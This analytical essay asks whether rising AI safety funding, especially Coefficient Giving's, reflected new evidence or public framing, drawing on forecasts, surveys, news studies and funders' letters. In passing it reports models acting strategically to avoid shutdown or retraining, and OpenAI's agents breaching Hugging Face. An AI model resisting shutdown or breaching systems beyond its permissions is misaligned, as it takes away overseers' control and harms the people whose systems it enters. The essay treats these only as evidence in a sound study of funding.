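The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier prediction questions) and 89 experts. They deliberated in four stages, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', even though the two groups had access to the same information and had argued for months. This makes it hard to say what an informed funder should have believed just before ChatGPT came out, a month after the tournament ended.

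Comparing the two groups' forecasting records has not settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025 and found that they did about equally well overall. Even if one group had done better, a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

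In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030 and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

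| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers show how a change in expected timing can change a risk estimate. Suppose, for simplicity, that a funder accepts the 2100 figures and thinks only these two worlds are possible. If it gives rapid progress a 20% chance, its overall risk estimate is (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%), or 3.6%. If a new model leads it to raise that chance to 50%, its estimate rises by two thirds, to 6%, even though it hasn't changed its mind about how dangerous either world would be.

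So a funder who says "AI is arriving faster than we thought" may also think the risk has risen. That depends on how much worse the funder thinks fast progress is, and the median researcher and the median panellist may see this differently. In 2023, researchers' predicted dates moved 13 years closer, but their estimates of disaster did not rise.

In April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question for the first time. It asked how much AI will affect society by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those the same people gave about nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose by only 0.07.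 About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

So people who follow AI came to expect more from it while funding was growing quickly. But the change is small compared with the near tripling in what Coefficient Giving expected to commit between 2025 and 2026. A high level on the scale is also not a forecast of harm, since agriculture and electricity did a great deal of good. The 2026 report gives no earlier answers from the same panel to the catastrophe question, so its results on that question are only a baseline for later comparisons.

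Public forecasting sites update faster than panels. Grace and colleagues note that on Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, the median date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Forecasters there can respond within hours, so the site's daily record could in principle separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter eight days later. However, the bond-market study found that a new model does not always bring the date closer. These forecasts also measure only timing, so a funder who saw that experts and amateurs expected general AI sooner would still have to decide whether that made a catastrophe more likely.

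### Funders who put a price on their own beliefs

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the FTX Future Fund published its probabilities about AI and offered money to anyone who could change them, which hardly any other funder has done. It estimated a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. It also estimated a 15% chance that, if such AI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because people lost control of the AI.

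The Worldview Prize offered $500,000 for an argument that moved the fund's 15% estimate below 7% or above 35%, and up to $1.5 million for larger moves. Outsiders can see from these thresholds which changes of belief the fund considered important. Under the earlier funding formula, raising the estimate from 15% to 35% would multiply the best total budget by 2.3, and lowering it to 7% would cut that budget by more than half.

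FTX collapsed before the contest closed, so nobody found out whether an essay could have changed the fund's three probabilities, or whether ChatGPT would have. If the fund had survived, it could have published them again in April 2023, after GPT-4, and in June, after the extinction statement. Comparing them would have tested the two explanations about as directly as one funder can.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar competition in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes. It asked for essays on two of the same subjects, the chance of human-level AI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe if such AI arrived by 2070. Entries closed on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy announced the winners in September without giving any revised probabilities, and said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

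Both top prizes went to essays that gave reasons for less alarm. One argued that long-term interest rates would already be higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. The other disputed an analogy with human evolution that some people use to argue that AI will suddenly escape control. The organisation still went on to raise its AI funding steeply. The judges may have rewarded the essays for being clear and original while thinking them wrong, or the essays may have lowered their estimates and later evidence raised them again. The contest came with no second set of estimates, so there is no direct measure of whether beliefs changed. The leaders' statements that their expectations had changed are therefore the main evidence of what happened to beliefs inside the largest funder.

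### The same question in different words

Even a funder that wrote down a probability every month would need to word the question the same way each time. AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of several questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction in two ways.

| What changed in the question | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
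| Fix the year and ask for the probability, or fix the probability and ask for the year | human-level AI in 34 years | in 17 years |
| Machines can do all tasks, or all jobs | 2047 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" as one of five outcomes, or extinction and similar outcomes asked about alone (mean) | 9% | 16% |
| Extinction risk as a percentage, or as "1 in X" with examples | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The first row compares two ways of asking for the same information, so it shows something close to a pure framing effect, which doubled the time researchers expected. AI should become able to do all jobs at about the same time as all tasks, yet the answers were about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The questions about jobs came after others about particular occupations, such as surgeons and truck drivers, which may have made researchers think harder about the obstacles.

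The change over time is more reliable than any single figure. Even the wording that produced later dates gave an estimate of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the combined answers in 2022. Someone who asked the question one way in 2022 and the other way in 2023 could have found a very different change.

The third row shows that the mean estimate can change with how the question is asked. Researchers gave the extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. When a random part of the same sample got a separate question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", their mean was 16%. The median was 5% for both questions. Having to assign probability to the good outcomes as well may lower the estimate for the bad one.

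Some wording effects are smaller than they look. AI Impacts asked one group about extinction from future AI advances and another about extinction from humans' inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. But in both 2022 and 2023, the median was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%. AI Impacts suggested in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the median was close to the divide between the two, where a small difference in answers could move it from one to the other. The 2023 figures support this, since 47% of those asked the broad question gave at least 10%, against 51% for the narrow one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

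The last row is harder to dismiss. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that two groups' answers differ by a factor of 750,000. One group gave a percentage, and the other filled in the X in "1 in X" after reading examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The second version both changed the format and supplied comparisons, so it mixes wording with information, as emphasis framing often does. A person who has just read about lightning may realise that 5% is an enormous probability for an unprecedented event, or may pick a tiny number because the probabilities in the examples were tiny.

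AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, nobody else has observed such an effect. It argues that someone who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher estimates than those who haven't, whereas the lightning result would lead us to expect lower ones. These are fair points about whether researchers believe in a risk of several percent. They are less reassuring for a funder, because a format that changed p by even a factor of two would matter as much as the extinction statement did in the earlier example.

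*Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics noticed that the experts had been asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, and the institute reworded the claim. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of panellists to call it rapid, would answer 25% to the question as asked and close to zero to the question as first reported.

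Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the framing of the AI Impacts survey biased its results towards alarm, and that Open Philanthropy had paid part of the group's costs. Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, therefore helped pay for the best-known measure of the beliefs that might have influenced its funding. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please anyone because money for the survey is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to $50 payments to respondents. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered a question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, as everyone else.

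Asking about a risk at all can still make it seem important. A team at University College London instead used an open question, asking more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports concerns very different from existential alarm. The response rate was only 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023. The two results are compatible, because an open question measures which risks are most salient to researchers, not how likely they think each one is. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about deepfakes, and in the 2023 survey 86% thought that AI-driven misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. The critics of 2023 worried that the public debate had made one harm salient at the expense of others, and the open question tests that better than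 any estimate of extinction.

Opinions about policy seem less sensitive to wording. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of Americans, a majority preferred binding oversight of AI under every framing tested, and 86% supported a guaranteed off switch. The institute campaigns for such oversight and chose the framings, so a pollster who opposed it might have found a framing that didn't produce a majority.

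### Danger in the news

The catastrophe headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments shifted opinions only a little, but real newspapers exposed their readers to much more of this coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They used software to label the sentences about AI by the kind of situation described, such as somebody issuing a warning or something being at risk.

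After ChatGPT's release, articles about AI rose from 132 a month to 842. The share with at least one sentence about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else in the sentences. Two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The earlier sentences had often presented AI neutrally or as a defence against harm.

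Newspaper coverage of AI grew much more than the share of articles that mentioned danger. The number of articles a month that mentioned danger rose 7.6-fold, from about 50 to about 377. Total coverage grew 6.4-fold, so the number would have reached about 317 if the share had stayed the same. Only about 60 of the extra 327 articles a month came from the change in emphasis. The rest came from newspapers writing more about AI, as they would after any popular new product.

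The collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the statement can have caused almost none of the shift, though the pause letter and Hinton's resignation fall inside the period. Much of the new danger language was about ordinary harms, especially fraud and abuse using AI tools. References to AI's risks that specified no harm roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences.

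A funder who read these sites in the spring of 2023 would have seen AI and danger mentioned together several times a week, but would have read little about extinction. If news coverage affected grants in that period by drawing attention to AI's dangers, we might expect more money for work on fraud as well as catastrophe. Specialist funders presumably read other things. The study also left out paywalled newspapers such as the *New York Times*, which the donors and officials in this dispute are more likely to read.

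Public attention to extinction from AI surged again in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that spread when millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss probabilities of 10% or 20%. The alarm followed a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, which drew more than 110 million views. Specialists had been quoting these numbers for years, but they were new testimony to nearly everyone else. LEAP's catastrophe forecasts closed three months earlier. If the panel repeats the question, it will show whether the surge in attention moved the estimates of people who already knew the numbers. However, the breakout of OpenAI's agents in July, which is evidence about danger, could also have changed their estimates.

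### One evening at Harvard

The clearest recent case of beliefs moving after a public event is a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the talk.

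Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported figures are the midpoints, so the median person only had to move up one range for the figure to rise by 20 points. The mean rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

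Another 40 people answered only the first survey. They may have left because they were unpersuaded or because it was late. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise across everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points.

Before Soares's talk, the attendees' median was already ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, partly because Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and partly because a talk with that title attracts worried people. The surveys also included the sentence from the extinction statement, which other pollsters had used before. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, as did 70% of American voters in July 2023. Among the 89 attendees, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after it, so attendees differed from the other groups by far more than their agreement changed during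 the talk.

The talk moved newcomers the most:

| How much people had heard about AI risk before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares read this as learning and add that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But framing can produce the same pattern, and greater confidence doesn't show that people had better reasons. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support any conclusion.

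Kestin and Soares waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had already heard. People whom Soares had just impressed might decide that they had known very little, which would put those whose views changed most in the "a little" row. Some may also have raised their answers to please the speaker, although the polling was anonymous.

People who heard Soares speak got new arguments, a vivid story about everyone dying, and an hour in a room full of people who took that story seriously. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show which of these changed anyone's answers. Randomly assigning people to hear the same arguments with or without the language of extinction would separate the effect of the arguments from that of the framing. A third group that heard a talk on another subject would show how much answers change just because people are asked twice. Kestin and Soares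 surveyed people on the same evening, so their data cannot show how long the 6.4-point change lasted.

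## What reasons did the largest funder give, and do they fit its grants?

Coefficient Giving is the easiest large funder to check, because it publishes many of its grants and yearly letters about its priorities. Its leaders cited public attention to AI as a reason to spend more only in the March 2024 letter, and there they mostly meant that politicians had begun to listen. They wrote far more about AI progress and about money, both their own donors' and other people's. Their account fits the grants fairly well up to 2025. The jump in grants in 2026 seems to be due more to money they expected from new donors than to anything they had learned about the danger.

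### A review that began with money

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, began reviewing how Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna should divide their money between global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks. In his letter of March 2024, Berger described three developments that shaped the outcome. Open Philanthropy had less money, FTX's Future Fund had collapsed, and AI had attracted wide public interest. He wrote that, on balance, these developments strengthened the case for spending more on catastrophic risks, provided that staff could find good enough projects.

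Berger had given a shorter explanation in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, published in May 2023, after GPT-4 and the pause letter but before the extinction statement. He wrote that the organisation decided on the review in the fall of 2022 for two reasons. Its programmes on long-term risks had matured enough to absorb more money, and its assets had lost almost half their value, so more money for one portfolio more clearly meant less for the other. He did not list the prominence of AI or the end of FTX's giving as reasons.

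The two letters are compatible, since one explains why the review started and the other what it concluded. But someone who read only the later letter could easily think excitement about AI had prompted the review. The decision came about the time of ChatGPT's release, months before the warnings of 2023.

Open Philanthropy first responded to the shocks of 2022 by pausing most new commitments on long-term risks that November. About a month after it lifted the pause, *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (Karnofsky 2023), by its then co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky, explained the new rules. Staff had ranked nearly all their grants of the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funds, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They then estimated how much they could spend each year without running out of capital for 20 to 50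 years, and set a bar for new grants to match. About 40% of the recent grant money would have cleared the new bar outright, and another 30% would have qualified under some conditions. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable overall estimate.

He still expected this funding to be "flat or up" in the coming years, because so many good projects now had no other funder. This is one of the few forecasts from before the warnings, though almost any outcome except a fall would have matched it.

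His 55% also gives a rough estimate of how spending would have changed if beliefs about AI had not. If only 55% of the old grants qualify, the set of good projects has to grow about 1.8-fold for spending to return to its old level. At the 50% annual growth that Berger estimated, this takes about 18 months, or until the middle of 2024. The higher bar alone would have produced roughly the small rise in grants seen in 2023, so that rise doesn't show that the warnings failed to move the funder.

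### The arithmetic of FTX's collapse

Berger said Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that FTX's fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future philanthropic money for the field by more than half.

Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. Raising a field from $1 billion to $2 billion does as much good as raising it from $2 billion to $4 billion, at half the cost, so each dollar does twice as much good in the smaller field. In the formula for the value of an extra dollar, p × S × k ÷ F, halving the field's funding (F) doubles the value of the next grant, even if the funder's estimate of the danger stays the same.

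The F in this argument is expected future funding, which was far larger than what FTX had paid. By September 2022, two months before the collapse, the Future Fund had reported only about $160 million of grants and investments. A funder that had never expected the tens of billions would have had much less reason to change its plans. The large change in beliefs at Berger's organisation was about another donor's fortune.

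Open Philanthropy's losses pushed in the opposite direction, because a funder with less money has to do more good with each dollar. Suppose a funder gives to AI safety until the next dollar there does only as much good as it would elsewhere. That amount of good per dollar is the funder's bar, and the best total for the field is p × S × k divided by the bar.

| What has happened | Best total for the field | Other donor gives | This funder gives |
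|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| The other donor disappears | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| This funder also loses money, and its bar doubles | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| It then doubles its estimate of the risk | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

The loss of the other donor and the loss of wealth nearly cancel. Together they raise this funder's giving from $40 million to $50 million, which roughly fits "flat or up". A near doubling needs another cause, such as a higher estimate of the risk or a larger supply of good projects.

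The same reasoning applied to one earlier grant. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. Berger wrote that after FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have met the bar. Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell, although neither the venue nor the danger from AI had changed.

The calculation has weaknesses. Berger uses logarithmic returns as a default for areas without clear data, and the calculation assumes that donors fund the best projects first. It also doesn't account for whether staff have time to make more grants. If they have no time to investigate the applicants whom FTX left behind, doubling the value of each grant won't increase funding.

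### What public attention changed

Berger considered how AI's new prominence affected the three criteria his organisation uses to choose causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought AI risk was less neglected in that people discussed it more, but he saw little other philanthropic money for it, so he considered the case for funding as strong as before. The other two criteria favoured more spending. He thought the new laws, summits and institutes had improved tractability, and he rated importance higher because he had come to expect more from AI.

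Only the gain in tractability came directly from public attention, and that attention later faded. In his March 2025 letter, Berger reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing models. A much-discussed series of US Senate forums led to no meaningful legislation. An organised lobby against safety regulation appeared, and France renamed its follow-up to the Bletchley summit the AI Action Summit and sidelined safety. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and provoked some of this.

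If the 2024 reasoning was sincere, Open Philanthropy should then have seen less promise in policy grants, and its totals suggest that it did shift towards other work. In *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected well over $500 million of grants for AI and biosecurity in 2025, more than 60% above 2024. The totals that Coefficient Giving later published for technical safety, security, fieldbuilding and biosecurity grew by 110%, from $198 million to $416 million. The forecast presumably also covers AI governance and policy. If the wider total was $550 million in 2025, up 65% from 2024, then grants outside the published categories stayed at about $135 million in both years, while grants within them more than doubled.

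This estimate is rough because it subtracts a forecast from a result, and the two may differ in other ways. A wider total of $500 million would imply that the remainder fell, and one of $600 million that it rose modestly. But under any of these figures, the 2025 growth went mainly to work other than policy, although policy was the area where public attention had supposedly made the most difference.

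### Why the growth came in 2025

Berger wrote that the 2023 expansion was "more about staffing than funding". A year later he judged that the organisation had still spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024 and was now "playing catchup". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. He also thought the organisation had been too slow to see how AI progress was changing the value of technical research.

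The funder explained that researchers had long predicted that capable AI systems might try to preserve themselves or exploit weak supervision, but had no systems capable enough to test. By early 2025, Berger could point to emerging evidence that leading models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained. Such evidence makes the danger more believable and lets researchers test countermeasures, so it raises both p and k in the funding formula.

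The organisation published a call for technical proposals in early 2025, with at least $40 million to give. According to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, the call helped to more than triple technical safety funding, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. Berger wrote in the letter that the main limits were now money and talent rather than useful research ideas.

The growth in 2025 could also be a late response to the warnings of 2023. On this explanation, the warnings brought applicants and political interest, the organisation began a big hiring round that autumn, the new staff arrived in 2024, and their grants appeared in the records in 2025. Berger's account supports part of this, since he regretted having had too few staff for the opportunities that appeared as AI risk became more prominent. If the explanation is right, framing took about two years to affect grants, and anyone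 who looked only at the 2023 grants would miss its influence.

Hiring can explain some of the rise but probably not all of it. The organisation grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024. If AI grants had grown in proportion, they would have risen by less than 50% the next year, but they rose by 109%. This comparison is crude, because the AI teams may have grown faster than the rest of the organisation.

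Evidence can also affect funding after a delay. In the March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he had begun each of the last few years expecting, on some level, that AI progress would slow, and that it had not. Someone who takes full account of the evidence should be surprised by slowdowns about as often as by accelerations, so repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that he was changing his expectations too little each time. Some of the 2025 funding may therefore be a delayed response to GPT-4, just as some may be a delayed response to the extinction statement.

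What the grants paid for is more informative here than when they were made. A delayed response to the political opening of 2023 should have favoured policy work, but technical research grew most. The framing explanation could still be right if attention first attracted the money, which then went elsewhere because the political opening had closed by 2025. In that case, attention would have to have changed the size of the budget without affecting its purpose.

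### The reasons given in 2026

The March 2026 letter gives the fullest account of a change in beliefs. Berger wrote that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He cited measurements by METR, a group that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. He also wrote that new models had reached benchmarks faster than most forecasters or domain experts predicted, but noted that extrapolating from recent trends is how financial bubbles form. He did not cite open letters, famous signatories or summits.

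Yet the same letter warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". Staff could spend their time expanding existing grantees or helping to create new organisations, which would take longer to use large sums. Six months later, Coefficient Giving was on course to commit almost three times as much as in 2025, and it had committed slightly more in August alone than in all of 2025.

The March letter already included the argument from faster AI progress, so that argument alone can't explain an increase not predicted in the letter. AI did keep improving after March, and OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. The funder also simplified its approval process that spring and began making much larger grants. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

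The clearest dated change between the letter and the autumn was in how much money the funder expected. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) set out its 2026 support for evidence-backed health charities. In July, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised that sum almost sixfold. The organisation explained that its expectations had "shifted a lot in just a few months" because much of the future money depended on volatile assets. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records Berger telling an audience that same month that his organisation might grow a lot, partly to spend faster ahead of the new AI wealth.

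A funder that expects other donors to give later has a good reason to spend sooner, even if nothing about the risk has changed. Suppose it has $200 million to spend over two years and returns are logarithmic. If nobody else gives, it should spend $100 million each year. If it learns that other donors will give $300 million in the second year, it should double its first-year spending to the full $200 million, because the first year would still have less money than the second.

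This seems to contradict the reasoning about FTX, where losing a future donor was the reason to give more, but the timing was different. FTX was already giving, and Open Philanthropy expected it to continue, so its collapse left immediate gaps. The new donors of 2026 had mostly not started giving, so their expected arrival reduced the value of later grants but not of current ones. Coefficient Giving added that organisations need time to hire and plan, so they get more from money today than from the same money in two years.

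Coefficient Giving knew the bet could fail. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes expected health funding as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that giving that goes to health. If each were half as large as expected, only an eighth of the money would arrive.

Growth in the supply of good projects does not explain the jump either. If AI commitments had grown 50% a year from $168 million in 2024, they would have reached $252 million in 2025 and $378 million in 2026. They were $351 million in 2025, and the September forecast for 2026 was more than $1 billion.

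### Do the grants match the predictions?

The funder's spending passes the persistence test because it kept growing after political interest weakened in 2024. This is evidence against a short burst of attention as the cause. It is weaker evidence against framing in general, because staff hired in 2023 can keep making grants for years.

Growth across causes doesn't clearly show whether news about AI drove the spending. In 2026, global health grew at least as dramatically as AI, though AI should have grown much faster than unrelated causes if news about AI was the driver. But faster AI progress also gives this funder a reason to spend more on health. In the July post, Coefficient Giving wrote that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that it would need less health aid later, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Either a change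 of belief about AI or a change in expected wealth would therefore lead to growth across causes. The best guide is the funder's own ranking, in which AI progress was "a secondary factor" for health, behind the expected money.

If new evidence changed people's minds, well-informed people should also have changed theirs least. Berger recalled that Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. An organisation with that view on record had less to learn from ChatGPT than most. Berger, a former sceptic, was among the people there who reported changing their minds. Emphasis can sway newcomers too, but he cited measured abilities, which favours evidence in his case. The Coefficient Giving post of September 2026 gives a more mixed picture, because its writer cites other experts' changes of mind as well as capability progress and personal experience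 of using AI.

### How far can readers trust the reasons?

Coefficient Giving's explanation of the same decision can change within months. In July 2026 it ranked its reasons for giving more to global health, with expected future funding first, AI progress second, and the donors' long-standing wish to spend faster third. In November, Reid announced another $3.5 billion and wrote that the reasoning was largely the same. But he described the increase as "driven primarily" by Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster, gave expected funding as one of two arguments for agreeing with them, and left AI progress out of his explanation.

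When several reasons are each enough to justify a decision, they have no single true ranking, and a writer may reasonably stress a different one each time without being insincere. The order of reasons in a public post is therefore poor evidence of how much each one mattered.

The letters also describe the staff's reasoning, but the money belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger said that his organisation recommends grants and does not ultimately control its donors' resources. He added that both donors had become more involved, and that their views would now be reflected in some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. A headline that worried one of them could have affected the budget without appearing in any staff member's explanation.

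Each of these documents had a purpose besides explaining the funder's reasons. The March 2024 letter came out while journalists were asking whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy, which gave the funder a reason to stress careful analysis and disagreement among its grantees. In the 2026 letter and post, the funder asks readers to apply for jobs and, in the post, to found new organisations. Talk of shorter timelines makes those jobs sound more urgent, and talk of coming donors makes expanding seem safer to grantees.

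Hindsight also makes past decisions look better. Berger told Smith in September 2026 that his organisation's early bets on AI "look quite prescient". He described the original reasoning as a low probability of a very big outcome. Such a bet can be sound even if the outcome never happens, and an alarming year does not prove that it was sound.

Admissions of error deserve more weight because writers have little to gain from making them. Berger wrote that technical spending in 2024 was too slow, that earlier technical grants had disappointed him, and that he had failed to object to Wytham Abbey. His disappointment with earlier technical grants is the most useful of these admissions because it explains why a funder already worried about AI spent so little on technical safety when attention was highest.

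### Coding the reasons in grant write-ups

Staff write an explanation for each grant they propose. A researcher with access to those explanations could count how often staff cite evidence and how often they cite attention. The letters cover only a handful of decisions a year, but they allow a small trial of this method. The table shows the reasons each letter gives for changing spending on catastrophic risks or AI.

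| Written | Money | Public or political attention | Progress in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Assets down, FTX gone | | |
| May 2023 | Assets down | | |
| March 2024 | Assets down, FTX gone | Policy work more tractable | Berger expects more transformative AI |
| March 2025 | | Policy appetite down | Technical research more productive |
| March 2026 | Donors eager to give faster, new AI wealth expected | | Faster than Berger predicted |
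| September 2026 | New donors expected | | Shorter timelines |

Attention appears twice, once as a reason for optimism and once as a disappointment, and money appears in five of the six. These counts are only as reliable as their categories. For example, Berger's remark about new laws and summits falls under attention, but Berger was arguing that grants would achieve more, which a funder should take into account. Coding the remark as proof that framing swayed him would be a mistake.

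A usable codebook would therefore separate at least two kinds of attention. A grantmaker may argue that the grant will work better because officials are listening, or may treat the attention itself as a reason to worry, for example by writing that everybody is now talking about extinction. The codebook should also divide evidence into findings about AI systems and expert opinions. Coders should record the date of each item the write-up cites, because a test result from June cannot have caused an approval in April.

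Some reasons fit more than one category. Coefficient Giving's September post cites the revenue growth of AI companies as a sign that transformative AI is near, but that growth also makes the funder's expected donors richer. The July breach of Hugging Face was both a finding about what AI agents do and worldwide news. Coders should mark such cases as ambiguous and report the results with and without them.

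A change in the mix of grants can also look like a change in the funder's reasons. Suppose 60% of write-ups for policy grants cite attention, and 10% of those for technical grants do. With 50 grants of each kind, 35 of the 100 write-ups cite attention. If the next year has 20 policy grants and 80 technical ones, only 20 do. The funder would seem less interested in attention, even though its reasons for each kind of grant hadn't changed. Comparing grants of the same kind avoids this error.

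Public write-ups of the grants have too little detail to show whether the funder's stated reasons fit them. For example, Open Philanthropy's list of highlights from 2022 describes its support for Redwood Research as paying for "research on aligning AI systems", which gives the purpose of the support but not the reason for it. Coefficient Giving says that it doesn't usually write in much detail about individual grants. Its fuller public explanations mostly concern unusually large grants, which may have been made for unusual reasons. Berger also warned that the public database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work.

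Internal write-ups would be better evidence of a funder's reasons, but grantmakers write them to win approval. If senior staff respond well to capability results, grantmakers will learn to cite them, whatever first drew them to the project. By March 2026, staff at Coefficient Giving were also sharing tools that use Anthropic's Claude to help with write-ups. A model that has learned the house style may add a standard paragraph on AI progress to every grant, and someone coding the write-ups would see a sudden rise in cited evidence. Shorter investigations could have the opposite effect by leaving less room for reasons.

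Karnofsky's ranking from the winter of 2022–23 is one way to check the written reasons against choices. Staff sorted the same grants into tiers by which they would give up last. If they had sorted them again in June 2023 and a grant had moved up with no change in its own work, that would have shown a change in what the staff valued or believed. Some readers of Karnofsky's post asked him to publish the tiers. Others replied that people would mistake a judgement about one grant for a verdict on an organisation, although several grantees offered to make their own tiers public.

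### Do other funders tell the same story?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives few reasons to compare with its grants. Its short statements of purpose seldom include any, and its recommenders do not issue a yearly account of why the total changed. Its giving hardly changed between 2023 and 2024 and, like Coefficient Giving's, did not surge straight after the warnings. The fund's figures cannot show whether Jaan Tallinn, its main donor in those years, already shared the signatories' beliefs or had some other reason to hold his giving steady.

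The British government gave different reasons. When it announced the taskforce money in April 2023, it talked about growth and public services, which reads more like a plan to benefit from AI than a response to a higher estimate of danger. A government also has less reason than a foundation to hide the influence of public attention, since voters expect ministers to respond to their worries. Britain's emphasis later shifted toward risk, and the taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, went on to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.
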